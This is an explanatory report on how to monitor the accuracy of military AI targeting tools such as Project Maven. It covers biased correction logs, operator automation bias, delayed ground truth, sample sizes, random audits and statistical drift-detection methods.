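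Even if analysts can add vehicles that the model missed, recall calculated from the log will be too high when they overlook most of the misses. Suppose the model detects 80 of 100 vehicles in the first month and 50 of 100 in the second, and analysts notice one in ten of those it missed. They would add 2 vehicles in the first month and 5 in the second, so calculated recall would fall from 98% (80 / 82) to 91% (50 / 55), while true recall fell from 80% to 50%. If the analysts were busier in the second month and noticed only 2 of the 50 missed vehicles, calculated recall would be 96% and the decline would almost vanish. Measuring recall properly requires a search that doesn't depend on the model, such as an audit of randomly chosen frames, including those in which the model flagged nothing.

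Retraining on the log can make the problem worse. The log contains many rejected rocks and tractors, but the only trucks under leaves are the few that analysts added. A model trained on it therefore gets many examples of false detections and very few of the targets it has been missing. Its precision may well rise while its recall stays at 50% or falls further, and managers could take the higher precision as proof that the correction loop works.

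### Deference and distrust

Real analysts also make mistakes, and these distort even the estimate of precision. Let p be the true precision, c the share of correct detections that analysts accept, and w the share of wrong ones that they accept. The share of all detections that they accept is then:

A = p × c + (1 − p) × w

If analysts made no mistakes, the share of detections they accept would equal the system's precision. Suppose precision falls from 80% to 60% while tired analysts begin to accept half of the false alarms, though they still accept every correct detection. The acceptance rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, so the log shows no decline. A unit could add images with known contents to the analysts' queue to estimate how often they accept correct detections and false alarms, then use those rates to calculate precision from the acceptance rate.

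Accepting wrong output because a machine produced it is a form of automation bias, or over-reliance on automated systems. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* links the bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting good output because it came from a machine. It lowers c and makes a model look worse than it is.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the best published measurement on people training for military service. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. Each cadet gave an answer, saw advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then switch. A comparison group of 702 civilians of similar age and education had done the same task in 2022. In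 the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

If analysts accepted only 8% of false alarms, the log would slightly overstate precision, showing 63% for a model whose true precision was 60%. But the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while a Maven analyst sees the model's box from the start. The study also couldn't test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine raised no alert. These errors hide a fall in recall. The study was also a 12-minute survey that the cadets took for a small amount of course credit. An earlier review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than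 when its accuracy varied. If that holds for military analysts, a model that has been good for a year could have the least vigilant users when it begins to drift.

The cadets also rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the civilians did. I don't think that is strong evidence of distrust.

The study counts anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the AI's advice. The number of trials suggests that many of these people were right from the start and already agreed with the AI.

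*Black Box Warfare*, a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, shows clearer signs of aversion. It tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). It found strong algorithm aversion, especially where collateral damage would be high, and explaining the AI's output reduced it. In monitoring data, the same model can therefore seem to perform differently in different places. If analysts accept every correct detection in open desert but only 80% of those near houses, a detector with 80% precision in both will appear to have 64% near the houses. Some of those rejections may not be judgements about the model, because an officer can agree that the object is a launcher and still refuse to strike it. The log therefore needs separate entries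 for "wrong object" and "right object, no strike".

What users are told about a model also affects how often they accept its advice. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told it was still in training. Announcing a new version as thoroughly tested might therefore raise the acceptance rate before the version has been shown to perform better.

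### Less time to check

Katrina Manson's reporting suggests that deference can develop with use, which a single experimental session would not pick up. She described an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. According to GZERO Media's (2026) summary of her account, the process has become so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. This is one man's experience, and he may have been accepting good suggestions. A log of his clicks would look the same whether the model was excellent or he had stopped checking.

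The number of targets makes her concern plausible. Ten reviewers each working eight hours a day would have 4.8 minutes per target at 1,000 potential targets a day, and less than a minute at 5,000, the figure Manson gives for Maven with language models. The real staffing and review times are not public. Manson told Hendrix that judging whether the military vets its decisions adequately would require it to disclose how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. She also asked Bateman whether users under pressure would first second-guess the machine or themselves. Recording the seconds between display and click would at least let a monitoring team give less weight to verdicts that reviewers had no time to think about.

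Automation can also remove operator corrections, because there is nothing to record once a person no longer makes the judgement. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found people at six points in the decision cycle that Maven's developers used. Computers were taking over at three of those points, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory.

Analysts under pressure also skip corrections, and they skip the most when conditions are worst. Suppose a model produces 1,000 detections on a quiet day with 85% precision, and 1,000 during a smoky battle with 60%. Analysts review 900 of the first batch and 200 of the second. Pooling the reviews gives 80% precision, but the true figure across both days is 72.5%. Calculating precision separately for each day and weighting by the number of detections removes this error if the reviewed detections are typical of their day. In a battle they may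 not be, because analysts tend to review the urgent or obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones.

### Different operators, and operators who give up

Two competent analysts can disagree about the same blurred shape. Suppose one rejects 10% of the model's detections and the other rejects 30% of the same detections. If the lenient analyst does 70% of the reviews in March and 30% in April, the overall rejection rate rises from 16% to 24% with no change in the model. Having both analysts occasionally judge the same images would reveal the difference between them. The log would need to identify the reviewer, at least by a code, which analysts may dislike if they suspect their superiors will use it to grade them.

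A correction log may be most misleading when people have abandoned the tool, as analysts in Somalia for a time abandoned Maven's first algorithms. For example, analysts might review 200 detections in the first week and reject 100. In the second week, only a few patient users remain, who review 20 and reject 4. In the third, nobody reviews any. A distant engineer who receives only the corrections could mistake this for improvement, because rejections fell from 100 to 4 to zero and the rejection rate fell from 50% to 20% before there were no reviews left to calculate it from.

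Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, make the same point about newer software, that operators bypass systems they don't trust. Monitoring can account for this by recording use as well as corrections, including how many people have the detection layer switched on and what share of detections anyone opens. Counting the people on the platform isn't enough, because someone can rely on Maven's maps every day with the detection boxes turned off.

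### Feedback on language models

Evaluating Maven's language models requires a different kind of record. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence data, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). If a model condenses forty intelligence reports into a page, an analyst cannot mark the result simply as a true or false positive, because many different summaries would be acceptable. Most users will edit the parts they dislike and send the summary on rather than reject it.

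The size of an edit is a poor guide to the seriousness of the error. Changing one digit of a grid reference in a 2,000-character summary alters only 0.05% of the text but might move a strike to a different village. Rewriting 40% of the summary to suit a general's preference for short sentences may correct no errors at all. Software can save the draft and final version automatically, but someone has to record why they differ. They could choose from a short list of reasons: wrong fact, claim unsupported by the sources, important omission, new information, or style.

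Precision and recall have rough equivalents for summaries. If a reviewer finds support in the reports for 18 of a summary's 20 statements, 90% of its statements are sound. If the reports held 30 facts that the commander needed and the summary included 18, it covered 60% of them. The same selection bias affects the second figure, because a user who reads only the summary can't notice what it left out. Fluent writing may add to the risk. Kane and Chaudhry warn that users could defer too much to well-phrased recommendations with precise coordinates.

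To make sense of a bad answer later, a monitoring team also needs a record of the user's question, the documents the software retrieved, the standing instructions it gave the model, and any settings that add randomness. The exact model version is especially important because, as Kane and Chaudhry note, generative models change constantly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release, and in May the number of vendors authorised to provide such models on its most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. A log that labels each output only as "AI summary" would mix several models together within weeks.

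The removal of Claude shows how little public evidence can establish about a replacement. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier. He said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, as Vincent reported. In October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, said the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both men had an interest in making the switch look smooth. Even if their accounts are accurate, user preference and speed don't measure accuracy, and users may prefer a model that writes more confidently but makes more errors.

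A better test would give the old and new models the same questions and documents, and have reviewers score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A unit may be able to keep a vision model's old weights for later tests, but it can't put new questions to a vendor's model once access ends. It therefore has to save a good set of questions, source documents and answers before the switch.

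## Scarce and delayed ground truth

An operator's correction arrives within seconds, but it is only another judgement about the same image. Finding out what was on the ground takes a separate effort, which in a war may never be made. For example, a drone's detector might mark a rocket launcher at the edge of a wood before the drone flies on. If the object is a launcher, its crew has good reason to leave within minutes. If it stays and a missile hits it, much of the evidence is destroyed. If commanders decide against a strike, the wood is still behind enemy lines, and they are unlikely to risk a patrol just to check the detection.

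Even in medicine, where patients have names and records, labels after deployment are often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable, according to Dolin and colleagues. Armed forces also work at a pace that discourages checking past results. US forces struck 13,000 targets early in the Iran war, and checking even one in a hundred would have meant 130 inquiries. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, who founded an AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that the biggest risk is that no one checks an AI tool's answer afterwards. Without that check, Lewis says, a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

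### Where later truth comes from

Several kinds of evidence can arrive after a detection. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Source | Usual delay | What it can settle | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor, such as radar or another drone | Minutes to days | Whether an object was there, and often its type | Units point it at objects they already care about |
| Battle damage assessment | Hours to weeks | Whether a strike hit, and how much damage it did | Covers only targets that someone struck |
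| Reports from troops, allies or residents | Hours to months | Type, use and who was present | Exists only where there are witnesses, some of whom may have reason to mislead |
| Captured equipment | Weeks to years | Exact type, and any disguise | Comes only from ground the enemy has lost |
| Casualty investigation | Months to years, or never | Who died and why | Usually starts with an allegation that something went wrong |

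A second sensor is the quickest of these, and it is most useful when it fails in different ways from the first. For example, radar can work through cloud that would block the view of two video cameras. The analyst should read the second sensor's data before seeing the model's label, or they may just repeat that label.

In a battle damage assessment, the military's routine check on its strikes, analysts judge whether the weapon hit, how much damage it did and whether the target can still function. A monitoring team instead needs to know whether the object was what the model called it. If a model labels an empty lorry as a launcher and a missile destroys it, analysts may record a destroyed launcher. Using a model to do the assessment doesn't solve this if the model handles wrecks badly, as Maven did with turretless tanks in Ukraine.

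The assessments can also be wrong about the damage itself. Before the ground attack on Iraqi forces in 1991, General Norman Schwarzkopf wanted air strikes to degrade Iraqi armour by at least half. The agencies tracking progress gave widely varying estimates, which postwar analysis showed to be inaccurate. A team that treated such estimates as ground truth would carry their errors into the model's score.

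Captured equipment is excellent evidence of type because an engineer can inspect it directly. But unless the crew abandoned the vehicle where the model detected it, someone has to work out which detection it belongs to, and video taken from several kilometres away rarely shows a serial number.

Casualty investigations are the most thorough source of ground truth, but also the slowest. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon had still not released its findings almost nine months later, O'Connor reported. Press accounts have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI. These causes require different fixes. An outdated entry in a target database has to be deleted, while a vision model that mistakes schools for barracks needs new training images.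 Until the findings are released, nobody outside the inquiry can say whether a model error contributed to the strike.

The findings of an investigation may also not reach the people who maintain the model. The Pentagon opened its second review of the 2019 strike on Barakat's vehicle after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR. According to Shabibi, Maven's part in that strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so outsiders could not have linked the case to a fielded model before then. Inside the Pentagon, making that link depends on whether the strike record names the model and its version. Lewis told O'Connor that AI tools lack features for preventing civilian harm because armed forces seldom request any. A field for the model version would be an easy feature to request.

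### Why struck targets mislead

Units are most likely to follow up the detections that led to strikes, but these are a poor sample for scoring a model because commanders choose targets partly for how convincing the detections are.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections. The 400 with high confidence scores are 95% correct and the other 600 are 70% correct, which gives 80% overall. Commanders strike 100 of these objects, 90 from the first group and 10 from the second. If they choose at random within each group, the model will have identified about 92.5% of the struck objects correctly. Now suppose precision in the low-confidence group falls to 50% when the trees leaf out. Overall precision drops 12 points, to 68%, but precision among struck targets drops only two points, to 90.5%.

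The real gap is probably wider, since commanders also want other intelligence to support a detection before they fire. The mix of targets struck also changes during a war. By July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. If the early strikes hit large fixed sites and the later ones hit whatever was left, a score based on strikes could fall even if the model handled each type of target as well as before.

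Casualty investigations have the opposite bias because they concentrate on suspected mistakes. Adding them to the strike file doesn't cancel the two biases unless someone knows how likely each kind of case was to be included.

Strikes give some evidence about recall when the targets were found independently of the model, such as through intercepted radio signals. If signals led a unit to 60 launchers that its drones had also filmed, and the model had marked 42 of them, the model's recall on that group was 70%. Crews that transmit may also hide their launchers less carefully, so recall could be lower for crews that stay off the radio.

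### How many verified cases a test needs

Even a perfectly fair sample has to be large enough. A unit that wants to know whether precision has fallen from a known baseline p₀ to a lower value p₁ needs about this many verified detections:

n = [ (z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Zarathu's online calculator, *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, uses an equivalent formula. NIST's *Sample sizes required* explains that such formulas approximate the binomial distribution with a normal curve. A z_α of 1.645 gives a 5% one-sided error rate, so a model still at its baseline will set off a false alarm one time in twenty. A z_β of 0.842 gives 80% power, so the test will detect a fall to p₁ four times in five.

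For a fall from 80% to 70%:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.458) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 109

For a fall from 80% to 75%:

n = [ (1.645 × 0.400 + 0.842 × 0.433) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 419

In the first case, the unit would raise an alarm if 80 or fewer of the 109 detections proved correct. At ten verified cases a week, checking all 109 would take 11 weeks. The second case would take 42 weeks, by which time the season and probably the front line would have changed. Halving the fall to be detected roughly quadruples the number of verified cases needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between p₀ and p₁.

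Both figures are optimistic because they depend on the unit knowing the baseline exactly and wanting to detect any fall at all. The test that Dolin and colleagues propose checks whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount, the δ of the monitoring loop. If users will tolerate a fall of five points, the test has to distinguish 70% from 75%.

| Question | Verified cases | Weeks at ten a week |
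|---|---|---|
| Has precision fallen from a known 80%, if it is now 70%? | 109 | 11 |
| Has it fallen from a known 80%, if it is now 75%? | 419 | 42 |
| Has it fallen by more than five points from a known 80%, if it is now 70%? | 483 | 49 |
| Has it fallen since last season, if it was 80% and is now 70%? | 231 from each season | 24 for the new season |

Breaking results down by terrain takes longer still. If the ten weekly cases come evenly from five kinds of terrain, the unit gets two a week from woodland and needs 55 weeks to collect the 109 cases required to detect a ten-point fall there. To measure recall, the 109 cases must be real objects that someone found independently of the model, which are harder to get than detections.

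Large drops are much easier to catch. A fall from 80% to 30%, the level reported for Maven in the Philippines, would usually show up in fewer than ten cases, or within a week. The number of cases needed therefore matters most for slow declines that users don't notice.

A unit that wants results quickly might run the test on each week's new cases. Even if the model's performance had not declined, 52 weekly tests, each with a 5% error rate, would produce two or three false alarms a year on average. Dolin and colleagues suggest "sequential looks" instead, which set a stricter limit at each look so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. Testing can also stop early if the decline is steep.

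### Why video frames don't count separately

Drone video doesn't relieve the shortage of ground truth. Every test that Dolin and colleagues list assumes independent data, but consecutive frames of one parked lorry are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent cases.

Statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect. If a sample contains N frames, with m frames of each vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two frames of the same vehicle, the sample is worth about this many independent cases:

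N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

A sample with 90 frames of each of 20 vehicles contains 1,800 frames. If the correlation between frames of the same vehicle (ρ) is 0.9, those frames are worth about 22 independent cases. An engineer who entered 1,800 in the sample-size formula would expect to detect a fall of two or three points. With 22 cases, the smallest fall the test could reliably detect is about 23 points.

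Errors on different vehicles can also be correlated. Ten lorries in one convoy share a road, a dust cloud and a camera angle, so a model that misses one may miss all ten. It is safest to spread the checks over many flights and places and to calculate the uncertainty from the variation between flights.

### Auditing what the model ignored

Random audits deal with the bias in struck targets and in operator corrections, which mostly concern detections the model has already made. An audit has five steps:

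1. List all the imagery from the period, including frames in which the model flagged nothing.
2. Choose frames by a chance process, with a known probability for each.
3. Have people search the chosen frames without seeing the model's boxes.
4. Compare their findings with the model's output.
5. Weight each finding by one divided by its frame's probability of selection.

Step 2 produces what ASTM (2008), an industrial sampling standard, calls a probability sample. The probabilities don't have to be equal, so auditors can search more heavily where they expect misses, such as along roads, provided they correct for it in step 5.

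In the following example, a unit collects 10,000 frames in a week. Each frame contains at most one vehicle, and the frames are spaced so that no vehicle appears twice.

| Frames | Number | Audited | Vehicles found in audit | Weight | Estimated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 500 | 100 | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Unflagged, near roads | 1,500 | 300 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Unflagged, elsewhere | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

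The estimated total is 500 vehicles, of which the model found 400, so its estimated recall is 80%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 86% (80 of 93 vehicles detected). The weighted estimate is fragile because the single vehicle found in the last row counts as 40. If the auditors had found none there, estimated recall would be 87%, and if they had found two, it would be 74%.

A model may be missing many targets even when an audit sample turns up no misses. A later edition of the same standard, ASTM (2023), covers how to set an upper bound on an unknown defect rate. If n random items contain no defects, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. Suppose auditors search a random 300 of 100,000 unflagged frames and find no missed vehicles. At that bound, as many as 1% of the frames, or 1,000, could still contain one. If the model made 400 correct detections in the same period, its recall could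 be as low as 29%.

The audit's main burden is the time spent searching empty countryside. At five minutes a frame, each person who searches the full set of 600 frames needs 50 hours a week, and 500 of those frames yield only 13 vehicles.

Some driverless-car systems reduce the volume of data by recording mainly the moments when the AI and the driver disagree, according to the National Academies. This is a good way to collect training data, but it can't produce a fair score by itself, because moments of agreement have no chance of being selected and weighting can't correct for their absence. A military system that used this method would miss every vehicle that both the analyst and the model overlooked.

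### Checking the labellers

The quality of an audit depends on the people who do it. Project Maven first used volunteers from the armed services to label its images, and Manson told The Wire China that their work was inconsistent and not good enough. Some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results, and Manson says labelling problems persist. The National Academies recommend labellers trained in both the software and the kind of data they label.

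Having two people label the same frames independently shows how far they agree, but the raw percentage flatters them when targets are rare. Suppose each of two labellers marks a vehicle in 50 of 1,000 frames, and they coincide on 30. They agree on 96% of frames, mostly because both leave 930 empty ones blank. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

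Two people who each marked 5% of frames at random would be expected to agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. The observed agreement of 96% therefore gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two people disagreed about 40 of the 70 frames that at least one of them marked.

A second labeller doubles the work. A third can add much less, since that person only has to judge the 40 disputed frames. Labellers can still agree on the wrong label, because a good decoy or a bad camera angle can fool them all in the same way.

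Small label errors can greatly distort estimates of recall. If a labeller wrongly sees a vehicle in 1% of empty frames, about 95 of the 9,500 unflagged frames in the audit above will be wrongly counted as misses, and estimated recall will fall from 80% to about 67%. The remedy is to check each supposed miss using a more senior reviewer or a second sensor, which should be practical because there should be few of them.

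As with operator corrections, the team can correct for labelling errors if it knows the error rates. Suppose the labellers judging a model's detections make mistakes 5% of the time in either direction. A true precision of 80% will then be measured as 77%, and a true 70% as 68%. The team can convert the figures back, but the gap it has to detect has shrunk from ten points to nine, and the number of cases it needs rises from 109 to 146. ASTM (2023) permits this correction only if the error rates are reliably established, which means testing the labellers on images with known contents.

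### Placing known objects under the sensor

A unit can get certain and immediate ground truth by placing the objects itself. It parks vehicles or realistic dummies at recorded positions, flies a drone over them as usual, and counts how many the model finds. Navies can do the same with dummy mines. To keep the test fair, the people placing the objects should vary the terrain, distance and concealment, and the drone's crew should not know where to look.

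A hundred and nine placements would satisfy the sample-size formula for recall. Fewer vehicles would be enough, because a crew can move one lorry from a field to a barn to a tree line, though results from the same lorry will be somewhat correlated. The placements use fuel, crews and flying hours that commanders also want for operations.

The weakness of this method is its lack of realism. The unit must test on ground it controls, with vehicles it owns or has captured, and its soldiers may not hide a lorry as carefully as an enemy who expects a missile strike. A good result is therefore weak evidence that the model will find the enemy's vehicles. But if the model misses a nearby lorry in the open, it will probably also miss one under a net, so a bad result is strong evidence of a problem.

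Friendly vehicles on operations could also provide ground truth, with almost no extra flying. Many carry devices that report their position, so software could check whether the model had marked each of these vehicles when it appeared in the video. This would give hundreds of cases in the current weather, though only for friendly types of vehicle.

### Using labels that arrive late

Late evidence is still useful if the unit can match it to the original detection. The National Academies want platforms to record sensor data in a usable form and send it back for retraining. Units also have to keep the data until inquiries end. If a unit deletes its video after 30 days and an investigation takes nine months, the engineers will receive a finding but have no video to match it to.

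When results arrive, the team should group them by the date of the detection, since a report in August may concern the model version and the foliage of May. It also has to allow for some answers arriving sooner than others. Suppose a model makes 100 detections in May, 80 of them correct. Real launchers that a missile hits leave wreckage for a satellite to photograph, while a mistaken shadow leaves nothing to find, so correct detections tend to get confirmed first:

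| Time since detection | Known correct | Known wrong | Unresolved | Precision among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 32 | 2 | 66 | 94% |
| Three months | 60 | 15 | 25 | 80% |

Measured this way, the latest month will always look better than it is. A manager who compared May's figures after three months with July's after two weeks would see a 14-point improvement that had not occurred. The simplest remedy is to compare both months after the same delay.

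The team can also correct the early figure using how quickly past detections were resolved. If 40% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones usually resolve within two weeks, the 32 known successes imply about 80 correct detections in all, and the two known errors imply about 20 wrong ones, so the estimated precision is 80%. This works only while the pattern of delays holds, and a retreat or a lost satellite can change it suddenly. The estimate is also very rough because it relies on only two known errors.

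For cases that never resolve, the team can at least calculate limits. If all 25 remaining detections were wrong, May's precision would be 60%, and if all were right it would be 85%. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than dropping the unresolved cases and reporting 80%. These methods need little beyond storage and record-keeping, but they take time, and in the meantime a unit has to rely on estimates that need no labels.

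### What labelling costs

The US government already spends heavily on labels. In September 2024, NGA, the geospatial agency that produces Maven's vision models, invited bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years (NGA, 2024). It chose the start-up Enabled Intelligence in September 2025 (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). Agency officials describe the project as the largest AI labelling effort the US government has undertaken (Breaking Defense, *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, 2025).

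The contract's ceiling averages about $101 million a year, and the agency may spend less. The contract also covers language and analytic models, and its published descriptions focus much more on training models than on checking them in service.

Audits look cheap by comparison. If two people each search all 600 frames in the weekly audit, at five minutes a frame and an assumed $100 an hour, the audit costs $10,000 a week, or $520,000 a year. That is about 0.5% of the contract's average annual ceiling. Twenty such audits, covering different regions and sensors, would cost about 10% of it. The actual price could be higher because the labellers need security clearances, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

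Ground truth is harder to get for objects that people can't see in the image either. If both the model and the labellers miss a launcher under a net, the audit will record the frame as empty and the lack of a detection as correct. Finding the launcher takes another sensor or someone on the ground, and a commander will usually want to use those to look for the next target.

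## Detecting drift from unlabelled data

A unit that verifies ten detections a week may still collect thousands of images a day, each with the model's output and a confidence score. A monitoring team can test these data for changes within days or hours, without having to find out what was on the ground. Most tests show only that the inputs or outputs have changed. Some methods also estimate the model's current accuracy, but they rely on assumptions that a new season or a clever enemy can break.

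### Comparing a recent window with a reference sample

The simplest test compares a recent batch of data, called a window, with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. Guan and colleagues treat this as testing the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, and raise an alarm when a measure of the difference passes a threshold. The test can compare properties of the images, such as brightness, or of the model's output, such as confidence and the share of detections in each class.

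For a single variable, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. If F_ref(x) is the share of reference values at or below x, and F_new(x) is the same share for the window, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

For example, if 30% of the reference images but 65% of this week's images fall below some level of brightness, D is at least 0.35. With n reference images and m new ones, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when D exceeds about:

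1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)]

With 1,000 reference images, the limit is 0.34 for a window of 16 images and 0.14 for a window of 100, so small windows can detect only large changes.

Brightness describes very little of an image, so teams often run each image through a neural network and take the numbers, called features, that it produces just before its final layer. With 512 features, for example, running a KS test on each at the 5% level would produce about 26 false alarms per window, so the team has to use a much stricter limit for each test. Separate tests can also miss a change in how the features relate to each other.

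Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a kernel, k, which is a formula that gives two images a similarity score, typically between 0 and 1:

MMD² = average k(ref, ref) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(ref, new)

If pairs of images from the same sample have an average similarity of 0.60 and pairs from different samples have 0.50, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.20. To decide whether that is unusual, software shuffles the images between the two samples many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If the alarm is set to trigger when the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the false-alarm rate is 5% per test.

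Both tests assume independent images, so the window should contain a few frames from each of many flights, as should a set of verified cases. The reference sample should also stay fixed. If the team keeps replacing it with last month's data, a slow drift will shift the reference too and may never trigger an alarm.

The best recent study of drift detection on aerial images is Almansour and Tonguz (2026), *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained three scene classifiers on one public collection and tried them on two others. On the harder of these, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then ran eight statistical tests from two free software libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 unfamiliar images. Larger windows generally worked better. With ResNet-18's features, the Cramér-von Mises test had a consistently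 high detection rate even at 16 images, while a test using the Hellinger distance had a low one until the windows grew. The Cramér-von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between the distributions of old and new data across the whole range, instead of taking the largest gap.

These results are encouraging, but the detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The collections also differ in location, sensor and how they were compiled, all of which change at once. This is probably a sharper change than most units would see from one week to the next. The ranking of the tests varied with the model and the collection, so a unit would need to try them on its own data.

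Defence test engineers can already use DataEval, a free computer vision library, to look for drift in unlabelled data. It works with JATIC, a set of AI testing tools developed for the CDAO. DataEval's documentation suggests comparing image statistics or features from new data with those from the training data to analyse why a model is getting worse. OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial* says the tests generally run on a whole dataset and need only moderate computing power. Neither source reports results from a fielded model.

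### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A test that treats each day separately can miss a small decline that lasts for weeks. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward. To detect a fall in mean confidence, the team calculates:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + μ₀ − k − x(t))

Here x(t) is today's mean confidence, μ₀ is the baseline and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it. The chart raises an alarm when the sum reaches a level h.

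Suppose the baseline is 0.80, the allowance 0.02 and the alarm level 0.30. If mean confidence falls to 0.70, each day adds 0.80 − 0.02 − 0.70 = 0.08:

| Day | Mean confidence | Added to the sum | Sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.08 | No |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.16 | No |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.24 | No |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.32 | Yes |

A fall to 0.76 would add only 0.02 a day and take 15 days to cause an alarm. A fall to 0.79 would cause one only by chance, because it is smaller than the allowance. One foggy day at 0.55 would add 0.23, which 12 normal days would remove.

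The usual measure of false alarms for such a chart is its average run length, the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. This depends heavily on how much the daily figure normally varies. By a standard approximation that assumes independent daily means, the chart above would produce a false alarm about once in 30 years if their standard deviation is 0.04, but about once every nine weeks if it is 0.08. Real weather tends to persist from one day to the next, which makes false alarms more frequent than the approximation suggests. The team should therefore set h by running the chart on past data from a stable period.

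Like the correction log, mean confidence calculated from displayed detections leaves out vehicles that the model has stopped detecting, so it may remain steady while recall falls sharply. A separate chart of scores below the display threshold can help.

### Conformal test martingales

A unit that has just moved may not have enough stable data to set a CUSUM alarm level. Conformal test martingales control false alarms without requiring the team to know how the data normally vary. They work in four steps:

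1. Give each new image a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar reference image.
2. Calculate a p-value, which is the share of all the scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. Ties are broken at random.
3. Bet on the next p-value. In stable conditions, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so no betting strategy has an expected profit. After a shift, strange images produce many small p-values, and someone who bets on small values makes money.
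4. Raise an alarm when the imaginary winnings reach a fixed multiple, c, of the starting stake.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds its bets from the formula 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on small p-values uses ε = −1, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and one of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn $1 into about $125.

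Under Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching c times the stake in stable conditions is at most 1/c. If the alarm is set at c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. By contrast, a daily KS test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about once every three weeks. The strict guarantee makes detection slower. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is an alternative that adds up the winnings from every possible starting time and guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least c observations.

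An ordinary conformal martingale responds to any change in the data, including harmless ones. WATCH prevents this by weighting its reference cases. It estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and gives similar reference cases more weight, so woodland cases count for more after a move to woodland. If the model's errors still look unusual after this adjustment, either the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the weights to work or the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), has changed, which is called concept drift. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps tell these apart. If both martingales raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift, while an alarm from the weighted martingale alone suggests concept drift.

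However, the weighted martingale needs labelled data, because it measures how unusual a data point is by the gap between the model's prediction and the right answer. The second martingale works on unlabelled data, so a unit that doesn't get labels promptly can still use WATCH to detect changes in the inputs, but not to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

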